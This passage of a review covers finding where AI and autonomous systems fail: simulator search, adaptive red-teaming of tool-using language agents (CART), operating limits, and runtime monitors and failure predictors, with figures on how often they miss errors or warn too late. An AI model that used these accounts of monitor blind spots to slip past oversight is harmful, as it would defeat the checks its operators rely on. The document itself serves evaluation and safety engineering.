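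Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They fine-tune it so that forecasts from small samples of its results match its worst results on large ones. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in a game where a model had to protect a password, and by a factor of 14 in a grid world with rare traps. Training the model directly for lower risk cut the error by a factor of less than 6 in the password game, but training directly for better results did about as well as their method in the grid world. Training a model to be safer doesn't always improve the forecast, because if it lowers every risk score by the same factor, the worst cases still lie above the line. Their method needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kinds, so it can't prepare a model for a kind nobody has thought of.

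### From simulation to roads and robots

GenBo, MLCSHE and adaptive stress testing all found failures in simulators, and none of the studies above reproduced those failures with a real car or aircraft. The closest thing to outside confirmation came from the ACAS X developers, who recognised Lee and colleagues' three-aircraft conflict as a known problem with coordinating in pairs.

Simulators had a mixed record of predicting how the robots in earlier sections would perform in the real world. At 10 m/s, the drone network's success rate in real forests matched the low end of its range in simulated ones, though the agreement is only rough because the forests were different. The 2024 BARN Challenge winner had near-perfect runs in simulation but failed every attempt on the hardest real course. The failure boundary found in simulation can therefore be far from the real one, and in the BARN Challenge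 the error made the robot look better than it was.

Different simulators can also give different results for the same scenario. *SimFusion* (2026) tests driving systems with a fast simulator and selective runs of a more detailed one, and it requires their results to agree. This can save a lot of time when a detailed run takes five minutes. But if the fast simulator puts the failure boundary in the wrong place, the search will use its detailed runs there.

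A tester can check a simulated boundary on a real machine without repeating the whole search, by running a few levels on either side of it and seeing whether performance falls in the same place. GenBo's pairs suit a test track well because the tester changes only the car's starting conditions, not the road. If the real boundary is in a different place, the simulator may still be useful for finding which factors matter, but the limits have to come from the real runs.

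### Searching for the limits of language agents

The same methods need some changes to work for language agents. A sandboxed agent is easy to restart from a saved state, and its failure rate over repeated attempts can replace the distance to a collision. It is harder to define how similar two tasks are. Two car positions 40 cm apart are similar, but changing one word in a request can turn it into a different task.

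Boundary pairs are still possible if the tester edits the environment and leaves the request alone. For example, the shopping agent that paid for a leftover banana would have placed the right order if the cart had been empty, a difference of one item. A tester could produce such pairs automatically by taking a task that an agent fails, such as sorting a crowded inbox, and removing messages one at a time until the agent succeeds. *AdaT²* (2026) brings boundary testing to conversational agents by transforming existing tests.

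Other work chooses tests based on earlier results. *CART* (2026) looks for unsafe behaviour in language models, including agents that use tools. It covers every category of risk early on, then focuses later rounds on likely weaknesses. It chooses strategies by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each strategy based on its record and picks the one with the highest draw. A strategy that exposed a failure in one of two tries has an uncertain success rate, so its draw is sometimes high enough to beat that of a strategy that succeeded in 40 of 100. The share of tests that fail in such a search doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, for the same reason that ACAS X's 18% didn't.

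Language models can also write the tests. They were the most common type of generative model in the studies reviewed by *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) used GPT-4o to write 10,000 environments in which a given agent would probably fail, then used a planning program to check whether each task was possible. For an agent that steers aircraft away from collisions, the planner solved 9,975 tasks, found 3 impossible and ran out of time on 22. GPT-4o's environments exposed many failures, but the paper's own search program also found many, and in more varied situations.

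The planner's check matters more as generated tasks get harder. A generator that keeps adding locked doors will eventually lock the agent in, and the success rate will then fall to zero however good the agent is, as it did in the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. Timeouts also need care because they are most likely on the largest tasks. Discarding them could remove the hardest tasks from the results, and counting them as agent failures could create a false cliff.

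Puzzle generators such as Song and Cai's have a complexity level that a tester can raise, and they produce tasks with known solutions. Generated office or software tasks usually lack both. A language model asked for a "harder" version may add steps, facts and unfamiliar tools at once, so a tester could not tell which of them caused a sudden drop in performance. A more informative generator would increase one kind of difficulty at a time, for example by adding five open orders to the same shop, and a solver or a skilled person would confirm that the task can still be done.

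## Setting a limit of use and watching for warning signs

Once testers know where a system's success rate falls, its operator has to decide which conditions to allow. The decision depends on the response curve and on how often each complexity level will occur. The expected failure rate is the average of the failure rates at each level, weighted by the share of runs at that level, like the fleet averages in the section on disengagements. The table shows this calculation for the steep and gradual systems from the first section, which both fail half the time at level 20.

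| Complexity level | Share of runs now | Share after a shift | Steep system's failure rate | Gradual system's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 66% | under 0.01% | 12% |
| 15 | 29% | 29% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

With the present mix, the steep system fails 7 times in 1,000 runs and the gradual one 166 times. If 40 of those 1,000 runs move from level 10 to level 20, the steep system's failures rise to 27, almost four times as many, while the gradual system's rise to 182, an increase of only 9%.

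The steep system is still the better choice by far. If every run were at either level 10 or level 23, the gradual system would do better only once 28% of runs were at level 23. But an operator who hired enough staff to handle seven failures per 1,000 runs now has to handle 27.

The rarest levels can account for most failures, yet they have the least data. In the present mix, the 1% of runs at level 20 account for 72% of the steep system's failures. By the 3/n rule, a level that is absent from 300 independent runs could still make up 1% of future ones. In the DeepRD study, about one random question in a hundred was deep enough to reach the drop in performance. If failures at hard levels also do more damage, the operator should multiply each term by the harm a failure at that level would cause.

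### How far below the fall to set the limit

For a logistic response curve, the level at which the failure rate reaches f is

c_limit = c50 − w × ln((1 − f) / f)

If the operator accepts a 1% failure rate, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the steep system's limit is 15.4. The gradual system's limit would be 23 levels below its midpoint of 20, so no level is easy enough for it.

A limit of 15.4 leaves no room for error. If the true midpoint is 19 instead of 20, the steep system's failure rate at the limit is 2.7%. If conditions are also two levels harder than forecast, the rate rises to 17%. Well below the midpoint, each level of error multiplies the steep system's failure rate by about 2.7 (e^(1/w)), but the gradual system's by at most 1.2.

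The safety margin therefore has to cover errors in both the curve and the forecast. Subtracting one level for the curve and two for the forecast gives a limit of 12.4. If the two errors are independent, a margin of √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 levels, may be enough, which gives a limit of 13.2. Subtracting the full three levels is safer because the errors can have a common cause. Rain, for example, could drive more people into a station concourse and also blur the robot's cameras.

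The formula also relies on the far end of a fitted curve, where the fit is least reliable. The operator should therefore test the chosen limit directly, which takes 300 runs without a failure for the 1% failure rate used here.

If testing hasn't found the point where performance drops sharply, a margin can't be measured from it, so the limit has to be below the hardest level tested. The crowd robot without a cap on its inputs worked well among 15 people but failed three times out of four among 17, so miscounting by one or two people could cause a collision.

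### Keeping a system inside its limit

An operational design domain states such limits as conditions of use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that safety claims apply only within that domain, so it is important to know when the system leaves it.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from aviation, a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its domain covers distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, up to 4° to either side of the approach path, in clear daylight with the whole runway in view. A simple program can check the aircraft's position and angle against these limits, but it could not check the weather because the images came with no weather records. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the training set were inside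 the domain, so Dario and colleagues discarded the rest before training.

Limits are harder to enforce for a language agent, because it may be impossible to know how many facts an office task involves until someone has done it. The operator may have to limit something countable instead, such as the number of open orders.

Operators can also widen the domain in stages. Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, a self-driving company has to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy ones 500,000. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence on at least 14 topics. According to the law firm Covington, the DMV will assess the substance of each case and must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk"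 (a term the rules don't define) before it allows deployment.

The mileage requirement provides little evidence by itself. By the 3/n rule, a car that completes 50,000 miles without a crash could still crash as often as once every 17,000 miles, compared with the human rate cited earlier of about once every 260,000 miles. If only 1% of the test miles are in dense traffic, the car has covered 500 miles there, so most of the evidence for safety in dense traffic has to come from the safety case.

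The DMV can now restrict how many driverless cars a company runs, as well as where, how fast and in what weather they drive. A speed restriction can move a system away from the point where its performance drops sharply without changing its surroundings, as slower flight seems to have done for the drone in the denser Helsinki forest. A restriction on fleet size limits how many cars can need remote help at once. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, but this won't clear cars that are already stuck.

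### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No operator can write a rule for every condition, so some systems also have a monitor that looks for signs of trouble during use. Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on the runway detector. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle. The second rejected images whose brightness, saturation, edges or amount of detail were extreme compared with the training images. The third examined the detector's internal signals and rejected patterns unlike those that occurred when its answers were correct.

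They used 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. All figures are percentages of those images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Position and angle | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal signals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Among the images that the monitors accepted, the detector was wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without monitors. On their own, the first two monitors barely beat chance, while the one that used internal signals caught errors at about twice the chance rate. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical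 use.

They then degraded the images in three steps. With random noise, the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected nearly everything at the mildest step, when the detector was still right 68% of the time. With a frosted blur, the detector's error rate reached 39% at the middle step, but the monitor rejected only 19% of images, the same share as for clean images. A monitor that warns early about one kind of change can therefore give no warning of another.

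*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested an alarm on robots that push, stack and fold objects. The alarm used two signals: a series of unfamiliar camera images and high uncertainty about the robot's next movements. When the alarm required both signals, it caught 91% of failures but also went off in 35% of successful runs. It went off on average 30% of the way through the time allowed. When either signal was enough, the alarm caught every failure but went off in 95% of successful runs.

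The usefulness of such an alarm depends on where the robot is on its response curve. If the robot fails in 5% of runs, 1,000 runs produce about 45 correct alarms and 330 false ones. Stopping at every alarm then makes sense only if a failure is more than seven times as bad as interrupting a successful run. If the robot fails in half its runs, 1,000 runs produce about 455 correct alarms and 175 false ones, so stopping is worthwhile even when failures do little harm.

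Designers often set alarm thresholds from successful runs in normal conditions, using a method that guarantees a maximum rate of false alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that this guarantee doesn't strictly hold once lighting, wear or operators' habits change. The guarantee is therefore least reliable when conditions are moving towards a possible cliff.

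### Warnings during an agent's run

Published predictors of agent failure often have a reported AUC of 0.85 to 0.94 (guessing scores 0.5). *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores may come mostly from telling hard tasks from easy ones. For example, suppose an agent solves one software task nine times out of ten and another only once in ten. A predictor that gives every run of the second task the same higher risk scores 0.90 without looking at any run.

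Early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when the comparison was limited to runs of the same task by the same model. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only when this score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The paper also cites work by Vasudev and colleagues in which acting on an accurate predictor's warnings lowered the success rate, because the interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

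These predictors can still help enforce a limit of use, because an operator who knows that a task is probably too hard can give it to a person before the agent starts.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence for warnings during a run, finding that a model's internal activations predict failure before its behaviour predicts it comparably well. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested activations and found little early signal within a task. The two results are compatible if the activations mainly reflect how hard the task is.

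A monitor may detect a failure reliably but too late. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied answers in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself until it runs out of space. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, and allowed false alarms on 5% of healthy answers. The probes flagged nearly every loop, but not always before it began. The first alarm came before the loop in 66% to 72% of cases for the model Apertus, just under 60% for Llama and 26% to 39% for Mistral. Alarms at random moments would have come before the loop in 25%, 34% and 17% of cases, respectively. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, the simplest probes gave advance warning in only 20% of cases for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

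Errors in an agent's record of its surroundings are a more direct warning sign. In Song and Cai's puzzles, they appeared a median of two steps before the first invalid action. But Song and Cai measured this lead only in failed runs, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. They also compared the record with the simulator's true state, which a deployed agent doesn't have. The closest substitute is for the agent to check its surroundings again, for example by rereading the shopping cart before paying.

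### Spread between runs and trained copies

Near a performance cliff, repeated runs start to give different results. The standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This is 0.22 at 95% success, 0.50 at 50%, and 0.22 at 5%, so the spread peaks in the middle of the drop. For pass-or-fail results, the spread adds no information beyond the success rate.

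If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, the peak comes at its half-life of 69 steps. Khanal and colleagues put it at 100 steps, but their formula gives the probability of exactly one error.

High variation in how closely an agent keeps to the usual solution path can help identify tasks in the transition zone. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), adherence varied most on tasks with mixed results, less on tasks the agent always failed, and little on tasks it always completed.

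Networks trained from different random starting points can also begin to perform differently from one another, as the crowd robots without a cap did at 17 people. The standard deviation between copies was 20.8 percentage points at that size and 1.5 to 3.4 points at every other. Zhang and colleagues ran each of the five copies 100 times per size, so chance explains only about 4 of the 20.8 points, and the rest reflects real differences between the copies. But at 15 people the standard deviation was 2.9 points, hardly more than the 2.2 expected from chance, so the spread showed where performance fell but gave no advance warning. Even this evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from five copies in one experiment.

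Comparing copies of a model during use may work better, since their chosen actions can differ before any of them fails. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measured disagreement between a few copies of a broadly trained robot model and detected failures with an accuracy eight percentage points higher than existing methods. They also warn that unfamiliar input alone does not reliably predict failure in such models.

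### Critical slowing down

As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Ecologists use this as a warning sign of sudden changes, and it doesn't require observing any failures. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) lists uses in ecology, climate science and the study of epileptic seizures.

A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose that a disturbance x shrinks by a factor a at every time step while new random disturbances keep arriving:

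x(t + 1) = a × x(t) + noise

As a approaches 1, recovery slows down and each value looks more like the one before. The variance of x is the noise variance divided by 1 − a². It is 1.3 times the noise variance at a = 0.5, 5.3 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99.

The evidence from AI is about training. Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later start to solve new ones, a change known as grokking. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) explains this delay in a simple classifier as critical slowing down. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found a different signal, based on the geometry of the training process, that appeared before grokking in 11 of 12 runs. Both papers study networks gaining an ability, and there seems to be no published test of whether critical slowing down predicts when a deployed AI system will fail.

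Slower recovery from disturbances may also be an unreliable warning sign. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that abrupt transitions in the class of models it studies show no slowing. False alarms are also possible. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) cites an ecology paper by Kéfi and colleagues titled "Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions". A language agent that starts each task afresh carries no disturbance from one run to the next, so there is no recovery to time between runs.

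The method looks more promising for systems that run continuously. A tester could nudge a drone off course at several tree densities and time its return. The queue for remote assistance behaves much like the model, because a backlog clears more slowly as the staff get busier. With one operator, a backlog of ten requests takes about 20 average handling times to clear at 50% of capacity and 200 at 95%. But tracking how fast the backlog clears would not have predicted the San Francisco blackout, which raised demand within hours.

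### What happens after the alarm

A warning prevents harm only if the system still has a safe option and enough time to use it. A slow robot in a corridor can stop, and an aircraft can abandon a landing. But a car in a fast lane needs somewhere to pull over, and an agent that has already sent a payment may be unable to get it back.

Waiting for more certainty uses up some of that time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes this trade-off for driving, where stricter control of false alarms often means slower detection. If a monitor takes two seconds to confirm a problem, a car moving at 50 km/h travels another 28 metres.

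If the safe option is to ask a person, false alarms also take up staff time. At the 35% false-alarm rate above, a hundred robots that each make ten successful runs an hour would send 350 needless requests an hour. When conditions get harder for all the robots at once, real requests add to that load, and the staff may be overloaded when the robots most need help.

### When the model changes

A new version of a model needs a new response curve, even if it is better overall. In Song and Cai's puzzle, GPT-4o failed sooner than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The monitor needs retesting too. De Negri and colleagues trained probes for three models using the same method, but the probes gave useful warning for two models and little for the third.

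California applies a similar principle to some changes. Covington counts seven kinds of change that require a company to modify its permit, including a different level of automation and different days of operation. Each brings additional mileage and safety-case requirements.

The operator may not have to repeat every test at once. It is sensible to start by using fresh tasks to test the old limit and a few levels on either side of the point where performance used to drop. If performance now drops at an easier level, the old limit is no longer safe. If it drops at a harder level, the operator still needs a full sweep before raising the limit, because the new version may fail at easier levels that the old one handled.
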